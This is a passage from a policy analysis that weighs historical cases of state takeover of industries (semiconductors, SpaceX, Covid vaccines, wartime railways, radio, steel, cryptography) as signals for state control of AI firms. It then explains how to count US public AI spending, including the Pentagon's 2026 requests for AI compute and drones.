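| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
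| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Federal purchases rose every year, but other buyers' spending grew much faster, so manufacturers could increasingly afford to turn down military work. A forecaster who looked only at federal purchases would have wrongly concluded that the state was gaining control.

The armed forces also wanted more than one manufacturer for each part. This policy, called second-sourcing, spread know-how between companies and kept any one of them from becoming indispensable. The companies owned their factories. When the Army put $14 million into transistor production in 1956, it paid for the engineering, while the twelve companies involved paid for buildings and equipment. Robert Noyce of Fairchild wrote in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research and development, much of it at the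 companies' own expense.

Some companies avoided public money because they expected it to bring government control. Bell Labs, which invented the transistor in 1947, feared that the military would classify it and told officials only a week before the public announcement. Slomovic notes that Bell could do this only because it had paid for the research itself. In 1979 the Pentagon started a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons, at a cost that grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. The contracts limited exports and publication, and Intel and Advanced Micro Devices cited the risk of such restrictions as a reason to stay out. The restrictions bound only the companies that took the money. By 1977 the federal share of all semiconductor sales was 12 percent, so companies could refuse government contracts without losing much business.

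### Commercial space launch

In 2006 NASA needed a way to supply the International Space Station after the Space Shuttle retired, so it agreed to pay SpaceX for reaching milestones in developing the Falcon 9 rocket and Dragon capsule. The payments totaled $396 million, a little under half the development cost, which easily passes the one-quarter test for a jump in spending. NASA then gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo in 2008 and a $2.6 billion one to carry astronauts in 2014. It also paid a competitor each time, Orbital Sciences for cargo and Boeing for crews.

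The type of contract affected government control as much as the amount spent. Under the older "cost-plus" contracts, an agency reimburses a company's expenses and adds a fee, so officials have good reason to inspect the accounts and approve design changes. Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for any overrun and makes more of the engineering decisions itself. *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam* (Phillips, 2026) reports that SpaceX's government launch contracts are still fixed-price, with milestone payments.

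A fifth of SpaceX's roughly $18.7 billion in 2025 revenue came from federal agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), which cites the company's share prospectus. The total includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the social network X, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, so federal agencies would account for a larger share of the older space business's revenue. The civilian side is growing fast, with subscribers to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, rising from 2.3 million in 2023 to 8.9 million in 2025 (Via Satellite, *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials*, 2026). Military orders are growing too. The Space Force awarded the company $6.45 billion in contracts in May 2026 (kamal, *SpaceX awarded $6.45B in Space Force contracts ahead of IPO*, 2026).

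Competition between suppliers no longer explains why SpaceX has stayed independent. In 2025 the company flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy launches in the main national security programme, and all five American cargo and crew missions to the space station. The government now depends on SpaceX at least as much as SpaceX depends on the government. Basenor's *SpaceX S-1 Filing* quotes a warning in the prospectus that the company may put its own payloads, including planned AI computing satellites, ahead of further government work. Some of the forecasts for AI assume that states demand control over suppliers they depend on. SpaceX is a test of that assumption, and so far the government has not demanded control of the company.

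The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must license each SpaceX launch, and after several failed tests of the Starship rocket it made further flights conditional on corrective work, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus. This resembles level 2 on the control scale. But Congress created the licensing system in 1984, long before SpaceX existed, and it applies to any American launch company, whether or not NASA pays that company.

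### Covid vaccines

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the US health and defence departments to develop and buy Covid-19 vaccines. The departments had committed about $13 billion to six companies by the end of 2020, and at least $20 billion to the whole effort by March 2021, according to *The Funding*, a summary by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. About $8.8 billion of the $13 billion went through agreements that were exempt from most procurement law and let each company negotiate who would own the resulting intellectual property.

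*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* traced $31.9 billion of public money spent on these vaccines up to March 2022. Of that, $29.2 billion bought finished doses, $2.2 billion funded clinical trials, and $108 million funded manufacturing and basic research combined. The remaining $337 million was spent before the pandemic.

Officials came closer to directing vaccine production than they ever did with chips. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* describes how they used the Defense Production Act to put 18 of the vaccine companies' supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the programme asked for 16 defence personnel to fill in as quality-control staff at two sites. Those powers were temporary, and the partnership had dissolved by January 2022 (GAO's *COVID-19*, 2022). A year later, Moderna announced plans to raise the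 price of its vaccine by nearly 400 percent. *If Left Unchecked* (Ramachandran, 2023) attributes this to the government funding the company without securing enough accountability in return. Senators called Moderna's chief executive to explain himself, but that is a level 1 power at most.

For more than two years, the federal government bought nearly all the Covid vaccines that Americans received, so a growing civilian market can't explain this outcome. Having six suppliers helped, because officials could drop one without losing the programme. For chips, rockets and vaccines alike, the state paid mainly for products or results, and the companies owned the means of making them.

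### Railways and telephones

The federal government took control of US railways on 28 December 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War. The railways employed two million people and made up about a twelfth of the economy, according to Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917-2009*. Wartime traffic to the Atlantic ports had brought the badly run network close to collapse, some companies refused to cooperate with the board set up to coordinate them, and workers were threatening to strike.

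Public money followed the federal takeover of the railways. In March 1918, Congress set the owners' compensation at the average operating income of the previous three years. Under federal management, wages rose, and the railways ran at a substantial deficit even though freight and passenger charges went up by 28 percent, according to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013). The companies remained the legal owners and got their lines back in March 1920, so the government's ownership share was zero during one of the largest takeovers in American history.

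Postmaster General Albert Burleson began advocating public ownership of telephones in 1913, before the war, and published a report of nearly 150 pages in its favour, but Congress did not pay for a public network. In June 1918, with a telegraph strike looming, he argued that spies might exploit private lines and that part of the system faced paralysis. The House voted 222 to 4 for a bill authorising a takeover, and President Wilson took over the telephone and telegraph systems in July, six days after signing it. According to Purple motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010), it is doubtful that any particular wartime need justified the takeover.

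The Post Office left existing managers in place under contract but made rival telephone companies merge, which puts the case at level 3. Higher charges and poor service made the arrangement unpopular, and the government returned the lines to their owners after a year. Janson and Yoo also blame the difficulty of running an industry that needed constant investment and had rapidly changing technology.

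### Radio and the founding of RCA

President Wilson took control of radio on 6 April 1917, the day the United States declared war. The Navy took over more than fifty commercial stations, closed the rest and ordered amateurs off the air. It also protected manufacturers from patent suits, which allowed them to combine inventions patented by rival companies. It bought stations and patents from two large companies, Federal Telegraph and American Marconi.

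The Navy had been building its own radio network for years before it seized private stations. Most of its low-powered shore stations had been running for four years by 1907, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). In August 1912 Congress voted $1 million for a chain of high-powered stations. The money covered the whole cost of the work then planned, so it counts as a jump in spending, with a lead of four years and eight months over the takeover. The Navy spent nothing comparable on the private stations it seized, which makes this the most doubtful case in the set.

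Legislation would have been a clearer sign of coming state control than spending. In the month it funded the stations, Congress also authorised the president to close or take over radio in wartime. It added a similar power over railways to an Army funding act in August 1916, sixteen months before Wilson used it. It gave him power over telephones only six days before he used it.

After the war the Navy asked for permanent control of the radio industry. Congress, angry that the Navy had bought companies without its approval, refused and banned further purchases. The government still shaped who owned the industry, without buying a share in it. Naval officials did not want to return the industry to American Marconi, which they believed the British controlled, so they approached the manufacturer General Electric about forming an American company. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was founded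 in 1919. Its charter reserved senior posts for US citizens and limited foreigners to 20 percent of the stock. American Marconi handed over its assets in return for RCA shares, and agreements with General Electric and the telephone company AT&T pooled the main patents.

### The steel seizure of 1952

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills, hours before a strike was due to start. The government had spent little on steelmaking itself. It bought weapons made of steel and gave the companies faster tax write-offs for new mills, which don't count as spending under the coding rule. Company presidents continued to run the mills under Sawyer's orders, an arrangement coded as level 3.

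The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against the president by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave it to Truman. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power for labour disputes and had decided not to. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers went on strike for about seven weeks. Wilson's takeovers had survived because Congress had authorised them, a difference that would not have been visible in the budgets of 1917 or 1952.

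### Cryptography before 2000

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on cryptography, and did it in secret. Then banks began to need encryption for electronic payments. IBM developed a cipher largely at its own expense, and in 1977 the US government adopted a version of it as a national standard after the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed it. Academic researchers also began publishing new methods. Some of them had public research grants, but the commercial products were developed with little public money.

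Officials relied on powers that Congress had created for other purposes. In 1978 the patent office, at the NSA's request, issued secrecy orders against private inventors of encryption devices, then withdrew them after protests. Arms export rules, which lasted longer, classed encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 they could get quick approval only for products with keys of no more than 40 bits.

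Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the national standard's 56-bit keys had 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many possible values as 40-bit keys. In January 1997, graduate student Ian Goldberg used a network of university computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Some companies also sold the weak version in the United States to avoid maintaining two products, so export licensing influenced what Americans could buy, which is level 2.

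The government also tried to gain control of encryption by spending, and failed. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over part of a research grant for Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher. Adleman objected because he feared limits on publication. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but left officials with a copy of the key. The Justice Department ordered thousands of telephones containing the chip, hoping to create a market, but hardly anyone else bought them. After years of pressure from industry and several lawsuits, the administration removed most limits on encryption exports in January 2000.

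### The two-by-two table

Two additions to the coding rule make the cases comparable. First, a jump in spending counts as a warning only if it came in the five years before the government took control. Otherwise, the land that Congress gave to railway companies in the nineteenth century would count as a warning of federal control in 1917. Second, routine safety licensing doesn't count as new control, because every rocket and vaccine needs it, whoever pays. Without the second addition, SpaceX and the vaccines would move to the left-hand column.

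| | Control at level 2 or higher | No new control within five years |
|---|---|---|
| **Spending jumped first** | Nuclear technology, Rolls-Royce, radio (3) | Integrated circuits, SpaceX, Covid vaccines (3) |
| **No jump beforehand** | Rubber, Anglo-Persian Oil, French computing, railways, telephones, steel, cryptography (7) | None (0) |

Rubber, oil and French computing are in the lower row because the same decision produced both the spending and the control. The hit rate is the fraction of control cases in which spending jumped before the state took control, and the false positive rate is the fraction of cases without control in which spending jumped.

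hit rate = 3 ÷ (3 + 7) = 0.30

false positive rate = 3 ÷ (3 + 0) = 1.00

likelihood ratio = 0.30 ÷ 1.00 = 0.30

Forecasters should not use the ratio of 0.30 to update the odds of a state takeover, because the false positive rate behind it comes from how the cases were found. Chips, rockets and vaccines are in the table because the government spent heavily on them, so the rate could only be 100 percent. Taken literally, the ratio would make a jump in spending evidence against state control. Multiplying the odds by 0.30 would lower a 20 percent chance of a takeover, or odds of 1 to 4, to about 7 percent.

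Recoding a doubtful case changes the ratio much less than filling the empty cell.

| Change | Hit rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/10 | 3/3 | 0.30 |
| Radio had no relevant prior spending | 2/10 | 3/3 | 0.20 |
| Vaccine orders under the Defense Production Act count as control | 4/11 | 2/2 | 0.36 |
| Add 7 technologies with little spending and no control | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1.00 |
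| Add 27 such technologies | 3/10 | 3/30 | 3.00 |

Spreadsheet software is one of the missing technologies. Armies everywhere use it, but private companies developed it without much public money and no state has tried to run it, so historians of state power have no reason to write about it. With enough cases like this, the same three hits would make spending look like a useful signal. It is hard to say how many such cases belong in the comparison. They should at least be technologies that a state might plausibly want to control, and whether spending looks useful depends on which technologies are judged to meet that standard.

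The left-hand column also favours famous cases. In a summary for Bunk, a history website, Hanna refers to hundreds of American companies taken over during and after the Second World War, most of them now obscure. Some lesser-known takeovers from the First World War fit the spending theory better than the railways do. The arms maker Smith & Wesson, for example, had a large government contract when the War Department seized it in September 1918, after it refused to reinstate workers dismissed for joining a union. If many obscure cases were like this one, a fuller list would raise the hit rate. Even so, the trigger would have been a labour dispute, and thousands of other companies with war contracts were not taken over.

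### State-owned plant as a signal

Total spending includes both purchases, which left chip and vaccine companies independent, and factories that the state built for itself. A narrower signal is state ownership of the plant that makes the product or provides the service. The Navy's radio stations are the only case in which state ownership clearly came before control. In nuclear technology and rubber, the state acquired the plants as part of the decision that gave it control. The signal is absent from the other seven control cases and from chips, SpaceX and the vaccines.

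The false positive rate is therefore 0 out of 3, and dividing by zero gives no usable ratio. A common remedy is to add half a case to each of the four cells. If plants acquired at the same time as control count as hits, the calculation becomes:

likelihood ratio = (3.5 ÷ 11) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 4) = 0.32 ÷ 0.125 ≈ 2.5

| Signal | Ratio if it must come before control | Ratio if it may come with control |
|---|---|---|
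| Any jump in spending | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| State-owned plant | 1.1 | 2.5 |

State-owned plant separates the cases better than total spending, but most of the improvement comes from nuclear technology and rubber, where it gave no advance warning. Its ratio as a leading indicator is 1.1, so it has almost no predictive value. It also missed the railways, telephones and steel mills, because the state could seize existing facilities instead of building its own.

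Three cases without control are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if half of all such cases had state-owned plant, a sample of three would have a one in eight chance of including none that did. The result also depends on how SpaceX is coded. SpaceX launches many of its rockets from pads it leases from NASA and the Space Force, and it can't launch without a pad. If those pads count as state-owned plant, SpaceX becomes a false positive and the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 0.8. Government-owned compute raises the same problem for AI, since a state can own a data centre and let a private company decide what to train in it.

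## How to count public AI money

In the historical cases, state control accompanied state-owned facilities and equipment more often than it accompanied high total spending, so a useful count of AI money has to record what the money buys. This is usually difficult because governments tend to announce one large figure, which may cover several years, include private investors' money or count drones as AI spending.

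### The procedure

1. Fix the year and the currency. The US fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, while Britain's financial year starts in April and China's in January. Convert foreign sums at the average exchange rate for the year, and keep the original figure beside the result.
2. Separate requests, appropriations, contracts and payments. Give each stage its own column, and never add across columns. For a contract, record both the ceiling, which is the most an agency may spend, and the obligation, which is the part it has legally committed itself to pay.
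3. Strip out private money from joint announcements. Most of the €200 billion that the EU announced in 2025 as InvestAI, for example, was money it expected from private investors.
4. Spread multi-year totals over their years. Use the official schedule if there is one. Otherwise divide the total equally and mark the result as an estimate.
5. Sort what is left into research, purchases of services, government-owned compute, loans and shares. Put anything else, such as the airframe of a drone, in a residual column.
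6. Mark what is secret or unknown. An unknown sum is not zero, so any total that leaves one out is a minimum.

Dividing a multi-year total equally among its years can hide the jump that a forecaster is looking for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, counted $20.4 billion in US federal grants and contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024. That averages $1.7 billion a year over the twelve years, but the figure for 2024 was about $5.9 billion. The report also cites an estimate that Chinese state investment funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. A yearly average of that total would probably hide a similar rise.

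### The Pentagon's $13.4 billion

In June 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy" in fiscal year 2026, which CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) described as a record investment. The sum is in dollars, covers a single fiscal year and contains no private money, so it needs no adjustment on those counts. But it can't be compared directly with the requests before and after it. The Pentagon had never before made autonomy a separate budget category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, and the next year's $53.6 billion request covers a wider category, "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (DefenseScoop, 2026).

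The $13.4 billion should be counted as a request. Some of it was also reconciliation funding that Congress had not yet approved, and some items depended almost entirely on that funding. Defense One (2025) found $137.2 million of reconciliation funding for small and medium undersea vehicles, compared with $4.8 million in the regular budget. An analyst who looked only at the regular budget would have seen a steep cut from the previous year's $53 million.

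Most of the work is in the sorting.

| Part of the request | $ million | Share | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial drones | 9,400 | 70% | Residual |
| Vessels on the surface | 1,700 | 13% | Residual |
| Underwater systems | 734 | 5% | Residual |
| Ground vehicles | 210 | 2% | Residual |
| Software and cross-domain integration | 1,200 | 9% | Research or services |
| Difference from the total | 156 | 1% | Unknown, perhaps rounding |
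| Total | 13,400 | 100% | |

The drones, vessels and vehicles account for about $12 billion, or 90 percent of the request. They need software to steer and recognise objects, but buying them gives a state no say over what OpenAI releases. Some of them may need very little AI. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, traced the money using search terms that included "remotely operated", which also describes a machine that a person steers by radio.

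The $1.2 billion for software might include some work with general-purpose models. CDO Magazine lists another $200 million for AI and automation, apparently on top of the $13.4 billion and equal to 1.5 percent of it. If both amounts went entirely to frontier models, which is very unlikely, that spending would total $1.4 billion, about a tenth of the headline figure. The Pentagon itemised no government-owned compute, loans or share purchases.

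The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) separately tallies federal computing research under the NITRD programme. For the same fiscal year, it puts the Pentagon's request for AI research at about $636 million, including AI work inside other computing projects. That is less than a twentieth of the "AI and autonomy" figure, and it covers all kinds of AI.

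Classified spending could change the total for the Pentagon as a whole. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) drew its military cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. The Pentagon's research office estimates that it knows of only 70 to 80 percent of what the armed services are developing in AI and some related fields, according to The Washington Times (2026). The right entry for frontier models in fiscal 2026 is therefore "at most $1.4 billion in this request, plus an unknown classified sum", rather than $13.4 billion, which is the figure for a drone programme.

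### Why contract ceilings mislead

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to prototype military and office tools. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, for a total of $800 million. Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reports that the Pentagon obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start, or about 1 percent of the ceiling.

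The total was still $2.0 million when officials last changed the federal record in March 2026, according to a copy on the contract-data site HigherGov. They had extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The $200 million figure comes from the Pentagon's announcement, so a dataset can list the same agreement at $2 million or $200 million, depending on which document the analyst uses.

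Anthropic's agreement also began with an obligation of $1,999,998, according to HigherGov. When the Pentagon broke with the company in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the cancellation of a $200 million contract. Most of that money had probably never been committed, but the public record may be incomplete. The Intercept (2026) had to sue for the paperwork on the four deals, including later amendments, and many of the more than 400 pages it obtained were heavily redacted.

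An agency sets a high ceiling so that it can order more later without negotiating a new contract. The gap between ceilings and obligations is just as wide across the government. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal AI contracts awarded between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion on them, about 8% of their combined ceiling of $91.8 billion.

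The choice of measure also changes the apparent growth. Potential contract value rose twentyfold from the preceding period, and obligations rose nearly elevenfold. But the earlier period lasted about 20 months and the later one about 30, so obligations per month rose about sevenfold. That is still a very large increase, but only about a third of the twentyfold rise in potential value.

Ceilings carry some information when an agency nearly uses them up. In September 2025 the Pentagon gave Scale AI, a data company backed by Meta, a deal worth up to $100 million. By May 2026 the work was "pushing the limits" of that deal, according to a company executive quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026), and the Pentagon replaced it with one five times as large. A forecaster should count obligations as spending and treat a raised ceiling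 as a separate sign of demand.

### Why keyword searches miscount AI

Denford and colleagues found their contracts by searching descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This is a sensible way to search millions of records, but it both overcounts and undercounts AI spending. A logistics contract that mentions AI once may count in full, although most of the money pays for warehouses and staff. A search for "AI" alone could also pick up work on avian influenza, which has the same abbreviation.

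The search also misses AI that nobody mentioned. GAO describes how the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot. The agency hadn't asked for one, so its stated requirements didn't mention AI. Searching for company names can also miss agreements. One of the four $200 million agreements went to AIQ Phase LLC, according to EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025). By elimination this must be xAI's agreement, but a search for "xAI" might not find it.

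The count can also rise even if agencies buy the same things as before, because officials and vendors have more reason to put the term "AI" in a description as AI becomes more popular. Stanford HAI partly corrects for this by counting only obligations made after AI first appears in a contract's records. If a ten-year software contract adds an AI tool in its eighth year, the count leaves out the earlier obligations but includes all the later ones, even any for other software.

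### What each data source misses

| Source | What it covers | Recent figure | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contract records, as searched by Denford and colleagues | Contracts that mention AI | $7.2 billion obligated, September 2023 to March 2026 | Grants, classified work, AI that the description omits |
| NITRD tally, from the National Science and Technology Council | Federal AI research | $2.8 billion requested for fiscal 2026 | Purchases and everyday use; no budget lines for the intelligence agencies |
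| AI Index, from Stanford HAI | US grants and contracts; European contracts | US: $5.9 billion in 2024. Europe: $3.7 billion, 2013 to 2024 | European grants; actual payments in Europe |
| OECD policy database | National AI programmes | No reliable total | Many budgets missing or given as ranges |
| Estimates of Chinese state funds | Investments in AI firms | $184 billion, 2000 to 2023 | Timing; military and research budgets |

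These sources give different figures even where they overlap. Stanford HAI counts about $5.1 billion of US grants for AI in 2024. The NITRD total for fiscal 2024 is $3.9 billion, although it should be larger because it also includes research that agencies do themselves or buy by contract. For contracts, the AI Index reports about $0.8 billion in 2024, while the keyword search by Denford and colleagues finds an average of $2.9 billion a year over a slightly later period. Taking one year from one source and the next year from another could easily create a false jump in spending or hide a real one.

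Comparing figures from different budget stages can also mislead, even within a single source. The NITRD tally's figure for AI research is a third lower for fiscal 2026 ($2.8 billion) than for fiscal 2025 (an estimated $4.2 billion), but the 2025 figure is money Congress had provided and the 2026 figure is a request. According to the Council, agencies usually end up spending more on such research than the president requests. The tally also comes out late. The president sent the fiscal 2026 budget to Congress in May 2025, and the supplement was published a year later, two-thirds of the way through the fiscal year.

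The European figures in the AI Index also count some maximum budgets instead of actual spending. Many European agencies buy through framework agreements, which set terms and a maximum budget for later orders, and they often do not publish the orders. Stanford HAI therefore reports the European and American results separately. The OECD relies on governments to describe their own programmes, so its database is more useful for finding programmes than for working out what they cost.

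Several of these counts miss AI spending in operating budgets. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) describes an early Pentagon inventory that left out both classified projects and those funded from operations and maintenance accounts, because officials could not yet separate out the AI in them. Such accounts often fund everyday use. A count that omits them will make AI look more experimental than it is, and may not show when the armed forces begin to rely on it.

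### Which money bears on control

Spending on chatbot licences is probably the weakest indicator of state control. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2025) announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. An agency with 100,000 staff could use the product every day and add only $1 to the count. From October 2026, a new agreement charges by use, at half the normal price. GSA stresses that the agreement involves no minimum order or commitment to spend, so agencies can leave at any time and OpenAI can't count on the revenue. Federal spending on chatbots is likely to jump in fiscal 2027 simply because the $1 offers are ending, which would not indicate a move towards state control.

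Buying a model for use inside a weapon is also a purchase of services, but it makes the government much more dependent on the supplier. GAO reports that the Army considered AI targeting software for a new infantry combat vehicle and received proposals of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licence fees alone would have come to more than $500 million a year for the fleet, and the Army refused. If it had accepted, it would have depended on the supplier to keep vehicles already in service working. Purchases of services therefore need two columns, one for tools that an office could replace within weeks and one for models that a military system cannot work without.

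Research grants rarely give the state power over a company, as the rubber programme showed. Loans can if the contract lets the state approve major decisions or take over assets after a default, so a loan's terms matter more than its size. Shares belong in the ownership column.

Government-owned compute differs from chatbot use because the state keeps what it buys. For as long as the chips in a training cluster remain useful, officials can assign the cluster to a company, refuse it to a company or use it for a model of their own, and a large enough cluster would make level 4 feasible. When an agency pays for chatbot use, it gets only the answers, and the developer still decides how to train the next model and whether to sell it.

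Most state clusters are too small to train a frontier model, and a count of clusters can hide this. Stanford HAI lists 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, but it counts a small university machine the same as a huge national one. The entry for each cluster should therefore give its cost, its computing power, the body that allocates its time, and how many state employees could train a frontier model on it.

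## United States budgets for military AI and the national laboratories

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", a programme of data centres, chips and supercomputers that the government would largely own. Congress had approved none of the money by 3 December 2026. The Pentagon's AI request a year earlier had listed no government-owned compute. Forecasters have more reason to watch this figure than any other in the US budget, because state-owned facilities and equipment were the better signal in the historical cases.

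### The three budget lines

The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, divides the $46.0 billion among three budget lines. Two belong to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs military networks and computing.

| Budget line | $ billion | Share | Type of money |
|---|---|---|---|
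| Major equipment, Office of the Secretary of Defense | 29.5 | 64% | Procurement |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, DISA | 4.2 | 9% | Procurement |
| Operations, DISA | 12.3 | 27% | Operation and maintenance |
| Total | 46.0 | 100% | |

The first line matches the "AI Arsenal" plan, which DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* also puts at $29.5 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* covers only the second line and treats it as the cost of the whole effort, although it is less than a tenth of the total. Adding the three headline figures from the press would give $79.7 billion.

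The AI Arsenal also shares its line in the package with a $1.0 billion investment fund, so an analyst who used the line's full $30.5 billion would count the fund as spending on data centres.

Account names are a poor guide to how the money is spent. A tally of federal AI research would miss the $46.0 billion because none of it is in a research account. The drone plan is in a research account, although it pays mostly for equipment, logistics and defences. About $94 billion of the $100.5 billion that the Pentagon lists as defence-wide research in the same package is for drones and for a programme that expands weapons suppliers and mineral production.

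The $46 billion also covers more than one year, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and the Pentagon's overview does not break it down by year. If it were spread equally over four years, which is only an assumption, it would come to $11.5 billion a year.

Two smaller AI items accompany it. One is $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are classified. The other is $500 million for "Pace Setting Projects", which would use AI to automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. MeriTalk also gives a total of $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. That total includes the $46 billion and systems such as Maven, which the armed forces use to analyse intelligence and find targets.

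### What the Pentagon wants to build

The armed services have been buying graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, in separate clusters as needs arose. The Department of War calls this inefficient and fiscally unsustainable. Under its proposed AI Arsenal, the department would build data centres secure enough for secret intelligence at several sites, and would buy the first GPUs and supercomputers for them during construction.

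The wider programme would add regional computing centres in the United States and abroad. They would support a "strategic training core" and operations alongside the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each region. Units in the field would get computing equipment in containers.

The training core matters most for state control, because a state that can train models has an alternative to buying them. But the Pentagon might train a frontier model from scratch, or it might adapt a company's finished model to classified data, which needs far less computing power. Containers and scattered regional centres are better suited to running models than to training the largest ones, because training at that scale needs many thousands of chips working closely together. The Pentagon has not divided the budget between training and running models.

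If the government ran a commercial model on its own hardware, the developer could no longer cut off service by closing an account, and it might not be able to see what the model was used for. It could still withhold the next version. The state would therefore have more say over how the military copy was used, while the company would keep control of development and the public product.

Some of the money would go to data centres that the government does not own. The Department of War says the programme includes investment in "specific contractor owned contractor operated capabilities", but gives no amount. Defence Blog's interpretation of "sovereign" as computing that the government owns and controls is therefore too strong for the programme as a whole. However, a Pentagon official described the AI Arsenal to DefenseScoop as government-owned. A cautious analyst would therefore count $29.5 billion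 as government-owned compute and leave the remaining $16.5 billion unclassified.

Data centres on military land could complicate the count further. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that in June 2026 House appropriators added language to their defence bill requiring scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases. If a company put its own chips in its own building on a base, the state would be the landlord but might have no claim on the computing.

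The plan is much less specific about people. In the AI part of the overview, the Pentagon mentions talent only as one of several things that the Pace Setting Projects, budgeted at $500 million, should help to build up. Some of DISA's $12.3 billion for operations could pay for staff, but it could equally pay for electricity, maintenance and rented capacity. The wartime rubber programme had the same weakness. Without people able to train a frontier model, the AI Arsenal would make level 4 on the control scale physically possible but would not achieve it.

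### The separate $53.6 billion for drones

The largest technology item in the package is "Drone Dominance", at $53.6 billion. Most of it has little to do with AI.

| Part of the drone request | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defences against other countries' drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software and controls that let machines work together | 4.5 | 8% |
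| Personnel, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 | 8% |
| Total | 53.6 | 100% |

The logistics money would pay for leased sites and thousands of container platforms. Only the $4.5 billion for software might pay for much use of frontier models, for example to turn a commander's stated aim into tasks for a group of drones. Much of the software work would still be on interfaces, mission control and testing.

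All of it would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to a Biden-era programme for buying thousands of cheap drones. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion, an increase of about 24,000 percent, with $1 billion in the regular budget and the $53.6 billion in the reconciliation package. A forecaster who treated any jump in "AI and autonomy" spending as the signal would have counted this one, but would have learned almost nothing from it about control over OpenAI or Google.

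### Why the AI money was in a one-time bill

All $46.0 billion was part of a $350 billion reconciliation package. The regular budget request for the Pentagon was about $1.1 trillion, which brings its total request to $1.45 trillion. The $1.5 trillion figure often reported in the press covers all national defence, including nuclear weapons work at the Energy Department.

Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave reporters three reasons for putting high-priority items in the package, according to Breaking Defense: the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to commit the money, the items were one-time increases, and some involved fast-changing technology. He named missile defence and drones as examples, but the reasoning fits AI chips at least as well.

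The choice was risky from the start because Republicans had only narrow majorities and elections were due in November. Breaking Defense already thought another reconciliation bill was unlikely to pass.

Even a successful bill might have paid for data centres slowly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* points out that the Pentagon had committed only half of its share of the large reconciliation law of summer 2025 almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee also objects that stopgap funding laws, which keep agencies running when Congress misses its deadlines, do not extend reconciliation programmes. In its view, companies invest in new capacity when they can expect steady yearly orders, which "one-time infusions of cash" do not assure. The committee was thinking chiefly of missiles, but the argument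 also applies to data centres, which need money for power, repairs and replacement chips long after a single payment has run out.

### The package in Congress

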